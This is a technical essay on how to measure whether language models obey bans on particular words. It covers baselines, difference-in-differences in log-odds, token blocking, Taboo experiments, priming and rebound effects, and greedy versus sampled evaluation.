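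Replies under the ban on the concept were 0.012 closer to it on the experiment's similarity scale than replies with no instruction, but 0.0115 further from it than replies under a ban on something unrelated. Both comparisons used the same replies to the concept ban, and both differences were statistically significant. The direction changed because the unrelated ban had itself raised the average similarity from 0.275 to 0.299, for reasons the experiment does not identify. Whether forbidding a concept appears to backfire or work therefore depends on which control is used.

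Before analyzing that experiment, Ramnauth and Scassellati removed any reply under the direct ban that named the concept, so the reported leak rate of 0% does not measure how often the model complied. This left only 375 replies, compared with 408 in the conditions without this filter.

The request control can also reveal a faulty test. If "Use the word Paris" fails to raise the score of "Paris" when that score has room to rise, the tester may be reading the wrong position in the reply, or the software may have dropped the sentence from the prompt. Finding no effect from the prohibition would then be weak evidence that the model ignored it.

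### Separating the prohibition from the mention

No single control isolates the prohibition. Comparing "forbidden" with "mentioned" holds the word constant, but the forbidding sentence may also have effects that any prohibition would have. Running the same comparison with an irrelevant word estimates those effects, and subtracting one result from the other removes them. With *L* for the log-odds of "Paris", the calculation is

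$$\left(L_{\text{forbid Paris}} - L_{\text{mention Paris}}\right) - \left(L_{\text{forbid violin}} - L_{\text{mention violin}}\right)$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. Suppose the user asks for any French city, and "Paris" has a probability of 50% (log-odds of 0) without an added sentence. The table gives invented values for the four prompts.

| Log-odds of "Paris" | Word only mentioned | Word forbidden | Difference |
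|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about "Paris" | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Sentence about "violin" | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The prohibition on "Paris" changes the log-odds by −2.5 − (−0.3) = −2.2 nats, which divides the odds by about nine. A tester with only the no-instruction baseline would see the log-odds fall from 0 to −1.0 and conclude that the prohibition divided the odds by 2.7. That comparison misses the effect of mentioning the word. Naming "Paris" instead of "violin" raised the log-odds by 1.7, while the sentence forbidding "violin" lowered them by 0.5 compared with no sentence at all. The three contributions, −2.2, +1.7 and −0.5, add up to the observed −1.0.

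If a model reacted to the word but ignored the prohibition, its score for "Paris" would be the same whether the sentence mentioned or forbade the word, apart from the general effect of prohibitions, and the calculation would give about 0. Both scores could still be well above the no-instruction baseline. Saying that a model "ignored" an instruction therefore requires naming the part it ignored and the control used for comparison.

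The calculation works best in log-odds, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. It assumes that the mention sentence is neutral. "The word Paris has five letters" might suggest that "Paris" is the expected answer, and "Paris is a word people often use" might suggest this more strongly. Averaging over several mention sentences makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Blocking as a known case of suppression

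Software can guarantee that "Paris" is suppressed by setting its logit to minus infinity before sampling, which gives it a probability of 0. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) describes the resulting distribution as the original one conditioned on not choosing a banned token. In the four-token example, blocking "Paris" raises "Lyon" to 0.665, "The" to 0.245 and "Rome" to 0.090, and keeps their relative proportions the same. The model's own scores at that position do not change.

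When a word is blocked, the remaining options keep their relative proportions at each step but not over whole answers. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix, and the most probable completion is `matrix_rank`, at 57.44%, but the installed version of the software no longer has that function. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has a probability of 19.21%, and the unrelated `matrix_power` has 0.20%. After `matrix_rank` is blocked, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70%, while the replacement reaches only 20.12%.

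This happens because the model writes the name in pieces. It first chooses `matrix` with a probability of 60.46%, which the blocking software allows because some valid names start that way. The model then gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the software blocks it, leaving only improbable continuations. Ruling out the complete name `matrix_rank` and rescaling all the remaining names would instead lower the probability of the first piece, `matrix`, to 0.55%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states more generally that exact conditioning requires weighting each possible next token by the chance that the model will go on to complete a valid answer.

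The ratio test should be used only at a single position with identical preceding text, because the ratio of `matrix_power` to `linalg.matrix_rank` rose more than 250-fold in a system that only suppressed. A model that uses the constraint should avoid `matrix` at the first step, before it reaches the forbidden piece. Similarly, a model avoiding "Paris" might begin with "The" rather than start a sentence that only "Paris" can finish.

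### Instructing, blocking and steering in the game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking with an ordinary instruction and a change to the model's internal state. The models played the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word for others to guess without using the closely related words listed on a card. The researchers transcribed 194 Italian cards and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. They tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the second of which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They used greedy decoding throughout.

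The instruction listed the forbidden words and also ruled out words with the same root. One form of blocking removed every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word before the model started, an average of 469 tokens per card. It sometimes removed too many tokens, such as 2,171 for a card that listed the exclamation "per la miseria", because "per" and "la" are also the Italian for "for" and "the". The other form let the model finish each word and, if the word broke the rule, went back and blocked its first token at that position.

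The third method, steering, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, then pushed the model's state away from those features as it generated text. They tried this only with Gemma, using a prompt that did not list the forbidden words.

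A description passed if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same root, and not the word to be guessed.

| Descriptions that passed | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words blocked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
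| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

The first row, the no-instruction control, shows that a quarter to a third of descriptions would pass without any ban. The instruction clearly had an effect beyond that. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b used a forbidden word verbatim in 1.0% of descriptions, compared with 16.0% with reasoning off. However, the reasoning runs also had a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In common software this includes tokens in the prompt, so the penalty may have suppressed the listed words directly and accounted for some of the improvement.

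Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words, and nearly all of its remaining failures came from descriptions that gave away the word to be guessed. The prompts had not told the models to avoid that word. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b gave it away in 12.9% of descriptions without a ban, 17.5% with either form of blocking, and 3.1% with the instruction. Blocking made the model use its next most likely option, even when that gave away the answer. The instruction reduced an error that it did not mention, as expected if the model had used the list to work out what kind of description was wanted. This is only weak evidence, because the instruction may have lowered the scores of related words together, and Gemma showed no such drop, with 1.5% in both conditions.

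### How guessable the descriptions were

A good Taboo description avoids the forbidden words and still lets someone guess the answer. To measure how guessable the answer was, Candussio and colleagues gave each description to a judge model and checked whether the answer's first token was among the judge's ten most likely next tokens. The results for Gemma's descriptions were as follows.

| Right word in the judge's top ten | Gemma as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
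|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Words blocked during writing | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The instruction raised Gemma's compliance from 34.0% to 91.2% but more than halved the share of guessable descriptions. Some loss is expected because the forbidden words are the most helpful ones, but blocking removed those words more thoroughly and reduced guessability less. The pattern was less consistent for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off. With Gemma as the judge, its instructed descriptions were about as guessable as its unrestricted ones (18.6% against 17.5%).

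Eight people also tried to guess the words. They succeeded with 15 of 64 instructed descriptions (23.44%), 24 of 63 blocked ones (38.10%) and 9 of 29 steered ones (31.03%). The samples are small, so the ranking is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference between blocking and the instruction runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points. People guessed more of the words from descriptions by other people, 85% when the writer had time to think and 95% when the description was spontaneous.

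In the human test, 44.83% of the steered descriptions also slipped into other languages, compared with 6.35% of the blocked ones and none of the instructed ones. Steering therefore changed much more than the forbidden concepts, and a checker looking for Italian words can miss a forbidden concept when the description switches to English.

The comparison shows that a compliant and informative answer is weak evidence that the model used the instruction. Blocking uses no information about the purpose of the game, yet it produced descriptions at least as guessable as those Gemma wrote when instructed. After each blocked token, the model continues from the new text, and its ordinary fluency can turn the forced change of wording into a sensible paraphrase.

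The study cannot show whether the instruction worked by suppression or by use, because it reports the token probabilities of the judges, not of the model writing the description. It also reports that the steering prompt left out the forbidden words, but does not specify which prompt the blocking runs used. If that prompt included the list of forbidden words, those runs combined an instruction with blocking. To settle the question, one would compare the describing model's scores at the same position with and without the list, and check whether good substitutes gained on other allowed words.

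### When suppression is enough

Suppressing "Paris" is enough to follow the instruction "Do not use the word Paris" when any other likely word will do. If the user asks for a French city and bans "Paris", then "Lyon" is a good answer, and it was probably already the next most likely word.

In code, software can rule out undefined variables with certainty, so the model only has to judge which of the valid ones fits best. Kim trained small models on an artificial language to learn only the relative probabilities of valid names, and used a filter to remove the invalid ones. These models predicted the next name better than models with ordinary training, even when the same filter was applied to both.

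Suppressing a banned word is not enough when the answer must also be true or informative. A model that is asked for the capital of France and only suppresses "Paris" may say "Lyon", which obeys the ban but is false.

It also falls short when the forbidden words stand for something broader. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character than in text the same system wrote without the instruction. Sensory words that weren't on the list were still 2.1 to 2.2 times as common as in users' messages, and the participants noticed the style. The study counted words from one open-weight model, and the two kinds of text had different purposes, so it does not measure suppression in the strict sense. But it does show how a model can largely avoid the listed words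 while only partly following the broader request.

A tester can often predict which situation applies before writing the instruction. Removing "Paris" from the baseline distribution and rescaling the rest gives the distribution that pure suppression would approach. If its likely answers already satisfy the user, suppression is sufficient, but the tester cannot tell from that question whether the model does anything more. To test whether the model uses the instruction, the tester needs questions where the likely runners-up are wrong and there is a better answer that the model would rarely give without the constraint.

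## Passes and failures when the most natural word is forbidden

A ban is hardest to follow when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana measured this effect with 2,500 questions, recording both the answers and their underlying probabilities. The figures here come from the second version (November 2026), which corrected errors in the first.

### The experiment

Each prompt asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one word. Some leave out the end of an idiom, as in "Don't count your chickens before they ____" (hatch). Others ask for a fact, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or for common knowledge, as in "A refrigerator keeps food ____" (cold). For the more open-ended prompts, Rana chose the target word first, had another language model write five candidate prompts for it, and picked at random among those that passed a blind check. Always picking the prompt most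 likely to produce the target would have biased the sample, because that likelihood is the quantity under study.

The model received every prompt with and without an instruction not to use the target word. The baseline probability P0 is the chance that the first word of the reply is the target when there is no ban. To compute it, the software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in one spelling *s*, then multiplies by the probability that the word ends there, and adds up the results for all spellings:

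$$P_0 = \sum_{s} p(s \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, s)$$

The word ends if the next token does not start with a letter or digit. The instructed probability P1 is the same sum computed with the ban in the prompt.

Rana calls P0 "semantic pressure". The name suggests a force, but P0 is an ordinary probability and saturates like any other.

Rana drew 16 samples per prompt in each condition, at temperature 1 and with a top-p of 0.9. The violation rate is the share of the 40,000 samples drawn under the ban that contain the forbidden word. Rana classified each prompt as a failure or a success by its greedy answer. The model failed on 624 prompts and succeeded on 1,876. A prompt counts as a success if the greedy answer omits the forbidden word, even if that answer is wrong.

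One-word replies also avoid a common scoring error, in which a search for forbidden text counts refusals and genuine violations as the same kind of failure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 replies in which 15 models used a letter the prompt had banned. Of GPT-5.2's 493 apparent failures, 443 were refusals that used the letter while explaining why the task was infeasible. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 566 of 628 were genuine violations.

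### How often the forbidden word appeared

| P0 | Prompts | Samples with the forbidden word | 95% interval | Fitted curve at the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% | 38.6% |

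Violations were about eight times as common in the highest band as in the lowest. The rate barely changed between the third and fourth bands, then doubled. Even in the highest band, more than half of the samples complied.

The last column comes from the logistic curve that Rana fitted to the samples:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(2.95 - 2.76\,P_0)}$$

On the curve, the probability of a violation rises from 5% when P0 is 0 to 45% when P0 is 1, and each 0.1 increase in P0 multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.3. The 95% interval for the slope is 2.53 to 3.01, so violations almost certainly become more common on average as P0 rises.

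However, the curve is a poor guide to the outcome of a single sample. It never reaches 50%, so compliance is the more likely outcome at every level of P0. Predicting compliance every time would be right for 77% of the samples, but it requires no knowledge of P0. Using the rate for each band instead of the overall rate lowers log loss, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, by only about 16%. Prompts with similar P0 often had opposite outcomes. In the top band, for example, the greedy answer contained the forbidden word for 438 prompts and avoided it for 465.

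### Comparing failures and successes at similar P0

Rana compared how far the ban lowered the word's probability in failures and in successes. In the top band, the probability fell by an average of 0.19 in failures and 0.90 in successes. Across all bands, the fall was 0.63 smaller in failures (95% interval 0.61 to 0.65). Among failures in the lowest band, the ban raised the word's probability on average.

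Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. Greedy decoding returns the forbidden word only if it still scores high under the ban, so sorting prompts by the greedy answer largely sorts them by P1. Rana acknowledges this and notes that comparing prompts within a band does not remove the problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the general error, called circular analysis, in which researchers group data by a criterion tied to the outcome and then find that the groups differ in that outcome.

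The effect can be large. Suppose many prompts have a P0 of 0.95, only two answers are possible, and P1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 after the ban. The prompts with P1 above 0.5 fail, and their average P1 is 0.75. The others pass, with an average P1 of 0.25. The average fall in probability is therefore 0.20 for failures and 0.70 for passes, and this gap of 0.50 comes entirely from splitting the prompts at the cutoff.

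The reported gap in the top band is larger, at 0.71. P0 cannot exceed 1, so the average fall of 0.90 in the successes means that P1 averaged at most 0.10, much lower than a pass requires. In the failures, P1 averaged between 0.61 and 0.81.

The averages that Rana reports still don't show that the ban worked in one group and did almost nothing in the other, because the softmax can make a moderate difference in suppression look like the difference between success and no effect. If a word starts at a probability of 0.99 and its log-odds fall by 3 nats, its probability becomes 0.83. If they fall by 7 nats, it becomes 0.08. Those drops of 0.16 and 0.91 are close to Rana's averages, but the smaller fall in log-odds is more than 40% of the larger one.

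Words in the same band can also have very different odds. The top band includes words with odds of 4:1 (a P0 of 0.8) and 9,999:1 (0.9999). Some failures may have started from much higher odds than the successes in the same band, in which case a ban of the same strength would have been enough for one prompt and too weak for another.

Forming the groups with separate data, the usual remedy for circular analysis, would help little here because P1 largely determines the greedy answer in any repeat of the experiment. It is better to group prompts by something fixed before the ban, such as the type of question, or to report the change in log-odds for every prompt in a band regardless of outcome.

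### What the ban did in each group

Rana also divided the failures by how the word's probability changed. The following table combines those figures with the ones reported for successes. The counts for successes are rounded from percentages.

| Change when the ban was added | Failures | Successes | Share of these prompts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rose | 170 (27.2%) | 240 (12.8%) | 41% |
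| Fell by 0.1 or less | 205 (32.9%) | 621 (33.1%) | 25% |
| Fell by more than 0.1 | 249 (39.9%) | 1,015 (54.1%) | 20% |

Rana calls the failures in the top row "priming" failures and those in the bottom row "override" failures. In an override failure, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to offset how strongly the question favoured the word.

The forbidden word's probability rose about twice as often in failures as in successes, a difference of 14.4 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 18.0). The definition of failure again explains some of this, since anything that raises P1 makes a failure more likely. This matters most for words that were unlikely to begin with, which usually have to gain probability before greedy decoding will choose them. Even so, the model answered with a different word on 59% of the prompts where the ban made the forbidden word more likely.

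The middle row, where the ban changed the word's probability by less than 0.1, contains almost the same share of all failures as of all successes. Its failure rate is 25%, the same as for all 2,500 prompts, so a change this small does not, on its own, help a tester predict the outcome. The failures and successes in this row probably started from different probabilities. A failure is usually a word whose probability started near 1 and stayed there, whereas a success is usually a word that was never likely.

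The boundaries between the rows are less precise than they look in the table. Even the smallest rise counts as "rose", and Rana found that running the same prompt in a different batch changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003, and by 0.04 or more in 10% of cases. Some prompts near the line between "rose" and "fell slightly" could therefore switch rows in a second run.

### Why "little changed" does not mean ignored

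A fixed cutoff of 0.1 in probability corresponds to very different changes in log-odds, depending on where the word starts:

| P0 | P1 after a fall of 0.1 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 4.7 nats |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.2 nats |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.4 nats |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.2 nats |

A ban that lowers a word's probability from 0.999 to 0.90 divides its odds by about 110, yet the prompt goes in the "little changed" row. A fall from 0.50 to 0.39 divides the odds by only 1.6 and counts as suppression. A word whose probability starts below 0.1 cannot fall by more than 0.1, even if the ban eliminates it. The 205 failures with little change may therefore include prompts where the ban had no effect and others where it had a strong one. Telling them apart would require each prompt's change in log-odds, and a control prompt that bans an unrelated word, which the experiment did not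 include.

In the top band, Rana's average probabilities for the target's first token correspond to falls in log-odds of roughly 0.9 nats in failures and 3.9 in successes, but the average fall in failures could have been much larger. If half of the failures went from 0.999 to 0.95 and the other half from 0.881 to 0.77, the average probabilities would match the reported 0.94 and 0.86, but the log-odds would have fallen by an average of 2.4 nats.

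First-token probability also falls less than whole-word probability, by 0.08 against 0.19 in failures and 0.71 against 0.90 in successes. This is probably because a token can begin more than one word. A model told not to say "cut" might write "cutting", and the first token could then keep its probability while the forbidden word loses it. On the 1,071 prompts whose targets are a single token in their preferred spelling, the gap between failures and successes was 0.67, similar to the overall result.

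### Passes that owe little to the ban

At least 818 of the successes (44%) were on prompts where the forbidden word had a probability below 0.2 before the ban. Most of these prompts would probably have passed without the instruction. The figure is a minimum because this lowest band has 1,004 prompts and at most 186 of them failed, since the other 438 of the 624 failures were in the top band.

The same point applies to the samples. Given the number of prompts in each band, P0 must average between 0.39 and 0.59, so without the ban the target would appear in very roughly 39% to 59% of replies, and 41% to 61% would pass. With the ban, 77% passed. The instruction made a real difference, but crediting it with every pass would greatly overstate its effect. The top band is a fairer test because the word would appear in at least 80% of replies there without the ban. With the ban, it appeared in 44%,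 so the ban removed roughly half of its appearances.

Accounting for the baseline also widens the gap between two models in the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues. With the ban, 97.4% of Gemma's descriptions contained no listed word verbatim, compared with 84.0% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning off. Without the ban, Gemma used a listed word in 52.1% of descriptions and gpt-oss-20b in 55.2%. The ban therefore reduced the share of descriptions containing a listed word by 95% for Gemma but only 71% for gpt-oss-20b.

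Banning words that rarely come up makes the problem worse. In the white bear experiment, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the concept appeared in only 10.0% of replies when the prompt did not mention it, and in 12.3% when the prompt banned something unrelated, so a model that never received the real ban would have passed about nine times in ten.

### When greedy and sampled scores disagree

Over the whole experiment by Rana, the two ways of scoring gave similar totals. The forbidden word appeared in 25.0% of greedy answers and about 22.7% of samples. In the top band the figures were 48.5% and 43.9%. On a single prompt, however, they can differ widely, as these invented cases show:

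| Probabilities with the ban | Greedy answer | Samples containing "Paris" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.45, "Lyon" 0.30, "Nice" 0.25 | Fails every time | 45% |
| "Paris" 0.30, "Lyon" 0.40, "Nice" 0.30 | Passes every time | 30% |
| "Paris" 0.28, "paris" 0.22, "Lyon" 0.30, others 0.20 | Passes every time | 50% in either spelling |

From the first row to the second, greedy decoding goes from always failing to always passing, but the violation rate in samples falls by only a third. In the last row, the forbidden word is the most likely answer overall, but its probability is split between two spellings and neither ranks first, so greedy decoding returns "Lyon".

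Top-p sampling brings the sampled result closer to the greedy one. If "Lyon" has a probability of 0.92 and "Paris" 0.08, sampling with a top-p of 0.9 never returns "Paris", although plain sampling would return it in about one reply in twelve. If the probabilities are reversed, every sample is "Paris". Rana's violation rates come from sampling with this setting, so they do not show how often the forbidden word would appear if every token could be sampled.

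Greedy answers can also vary between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when other users' requests share the batch, and the rounding differences can reverse such a close ranking.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides some evidence of how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Rana used. Larsen sent it 876 harmful requests, five times each at every temperature, and had another model judge whether it refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict varied on 9.2% of the requests with greedy decoding and on 22.8% at temperature 1. The judge's own inconsistency accounted for at least 9 of the 81 greedy cases. These rates may not apply to forbidden words, because refusing a request is a different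 task from avoiding a word and a judge's verdict is less precise than a text search.

Research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model, provides clearer examples of models that pass under greedy decoding but still have a problem. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that models which appeared to have lost the information under greedy decoding revealed it when sampled. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report the same for almost all the methods they tested. One of their questions was which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, even at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favors the top-ranked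 token.

A comparison model retrained without the material also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. The number is not hard to guess from the question, so a few hits in many samples do not prove that a model remembers the answer. The number of hits needs to be compared with a baseline, as do counts of forbidden words.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also describe how a sensitive answer can leak in full even when its first token has a low probability. Greedy decoding never picks that token, but sampling occasionally does, and the model then gives the remaining tokens high probabilities. The same could happen with a forbidden word of several tokens. If the first token has a probability of 0.05 and the others then have probabilities close to 1, the whole word will appear in nearly 5% of samples but in no greedy answer.

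Greedy scoring suits a product that always uses greedy decoding. For any other product, the tester should sample at the temperature and top-p that users will get.

### What one pass is worth

A single sampled pass says very little about future replies. Scholten and colleagues use a standard statistical bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to limit the chance that the next sample will fail. If all *n* samples pass, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

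$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one pass, the failure probability could still be as high as 95%. After 16 passes, the number of samples Rana drew per prompt in each condition, it could be as high as 17%. Lowering this upper limit below 5% takes 59 passes, and lowering it below 1% takes 299.

For a one-word reply, P1 is the failure rate under plain sampling at temperature 1. Where the full scores are available, reading P1 therefore takes much less computation than estimating that rate from repeated samples. In a longer reply, the word could also appear at later positions, so reading one position is not enough.

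When some of the samples fail, it matters whether the application needs one good reply or needs every reply to comply. If *c* of *n* samples comply, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives these estimates for a set of *k* replies:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one complies}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{all comply}) = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 12 of 16 samples avoid the forbidden word. The estimated chance that at least one of four replies complies is over 99.9%, but the chance that all four do is only 27%. The formulas assume that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. That is reasonable for separate conversations but not within a single one, where a forbidden word used in one reply becomes part of the model's input for the next.

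Models can rank differently on these measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31%, and second on estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, at 46.89%.

An average violation rate can also hide large differences between prompts. In Rana's top band, where the rate was 44%, P1 averaged at most 0.10 in successes and at least 0.61 in failures, so many prompts would nearly always pass and many others would usually fail. If every prompt instead failed 44% of the time, almost none would get through 16 samples without a violation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that much of the risk in actual use often comes from the queries with the highest failure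 probabilities. Someone deciding whether a ban is safe to rely on therefore needs the highest values of P1 among realistic prompts as well as the average.

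## When naming a forbidden word makes it more likely

Telling a model not to use a word can raise that word's score, an effect called priming. When this happens, deleting the instruction "Do not use the word Paris" might make "Paris" less likely. If the model ignores the instruction, the score barely changes, and if it suppresses the word, the score falls.

The idea comes from psychology. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear for five minutes, but the students still thought of it more than once a minute. When they were then asked to think about the bear, they reported more thoughts of it than students who had been asked to think about it from the start.

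*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) applied the idea to language models, claiming that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt forbids it. Rana's results partly fit this claim, since the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of failures. However, the comparison prompt never named the word, so the rise could come from the prohibition or just from the word appearing in the prompt.

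### The effect of a mention alone

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how mentioning a word changes its probability when no instruction forbids it. They put a short context before a factual question and checked whether a word from the context became more likely as the answer. Sometimes the context was a single random word, as in "Promotion What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The context word became more likely in all five models, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Such words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention could make them 10 to 100 times as likely.

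Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write the effect of a context *c* on a word *w* in it, given a question *q*, as

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)$$

Multiplying a rare word's probability by 10 to 100 raises its log-odds by about 2.3 to 4.6 nats. If naming a word in a ban has a similar effect, the prohibition has to lower the log-odds by that much to make the word as unlikely as it would be if the prompt never named it.

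Users should notice priming most for words that were plausible answers but not the most likely one. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.34, but only from 0.0001 to 0.001 or from 0.99 to 0.999.

The effect of mentioning a word can grow or shrink with model size, depending on the context. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on questions such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured how much more a context raised the logit of its own word than that of the correct answer. For a random word such as "Calculator", this gap grew from 0.73 nats in the smallest model to 2.18 in the largest. For a related sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it shrank from 5.71 to 0.55. Liu and Chu scored whole sentences in 26 models and also found that the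 effect weakened as models grew. None of these contexts contained a ban, but a ban is also a meaningful sentence, so its mention effect may shrink with size too.

### Rebound after filler text

In their white bear experiment, Mann and colleagues tested bans on nine open-weight language models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. They used about 5,000 prompts, released as ReboundBench, each with a topic, a ban and some filler. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids mentioning sheep, then adds a sentence about cows and pigs as sources of food. The filler has up to 1,024 tokens and comes in three types. Semantic filler is about the topic, syntactic filler is grammatical but has little content, and repetition restates the surrounding text. After the filler, they measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. All the forbidden words were single-token common nouns.

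They defined two scores. One uses surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* and is measured in bits, so a word loses one bit of surprisal each time its probability doubles. The surprisal difference compares the forbidden word after a given amount of filler with the same word after the longest filler:

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p_{\text{ban}}(\ell) - \operatorname{mean}\left[\log_2 p_{\text{ban}} \mid \ell \ge 0.95\right]$$

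Here *ℓ* is the filler's length as a percentile for that model, so the baseline is the longest 5% of fillers. A positive value counts as "ironic rebound".

The suppression score instead compares the ban with a neutral prompt that omits the instruction but has the same length *L* of filler, averaged over topics and words:

$$S(L) = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p_{\text{neutral}}(L) - \log p_{\text{ban}}(L)\right]$$

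With this score, rebound is negative.

The table gives the area under the positive part of the surprisal difference. Because *ℓ* runs from 0 to 1, this area is the average rebound in bits, with values below the baseline counted as zero.

| Average rebound, in bits | Semantic filler | Syntactic filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
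| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic filler causes the strongest rebound and that repetition helps suppression, and a later version of their paper keeps both findings. The averages over the nine models are consistent with this (2.65 bits for semantic filler, 2.17 for syntactic filler and 1.45 for repetition), but semantic filler caused the most rebound in only five of the nine. In Bloom, repetition caused slightly more rebound than semantic filler.

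Rebound was strongest after short filler and faded quickly as the filler got longer. In every combination of model and filler except gpt-oss-20b with repetition, it had fallen to half its peak by the 23rd percentile of filler length.

The clear exception is gpt-oss-20b, which showed almost no rebound. Size can't explain this, because GPT-NeoX-20B is about as large and had the highest average rebound. Mann and colleagues suggest that a larger share of synthetic training data or a difference in architecture may be the cause, but they did not test either explanation. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia, learned only to continue text, so a rebound in them is weak evidence about how a model trained to follow instructions responds to a ban.

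Models that scored neutral and negative sentences about the same concept more differently tended to have longer-lasting rebound, with a correlation of about 0.44. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this one could easily be due to chance.

### Two baselines that can disagree

The surprisal difference and the suppression score share only one quantity, the forbidden word's probability under the ban at the length being tested. They can therefore point in opposite directions, as these invented probabilities for "sheep" show:

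| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, short filler | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Ban, short filler | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ban, longest filler | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Surprisal difference | +2 bits (rebound) | −1 bit (suppression) |
| Suppression score | +1.39 nats (suppression) | −0.69 nats (rebound) |

In case A, the ban cuts the word's probability to a quarter of its value in the neutral prompt. The surprisal difference still shows a rebound, because "sheep" is even less likely after the longest filler. In case B, the ban doubles the word's probability, but the surprisal difference shows suppression.

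Mann and colleagues report values only for the surprisal difference, so their conclusion that models become more likely to output a word after a ban depends on the comparison with long filler. They treat the long-filler value as the word's natural probability, reasoning that the instruction has the least influence there. But lengthening the filler also moves the mention of "sheep" further away and changes the text just before the scored position. A sentence about cows and pigs could make "sheep" more likely without any instruction, and a thousand tokens on some other aspect of farming could make it less likely.

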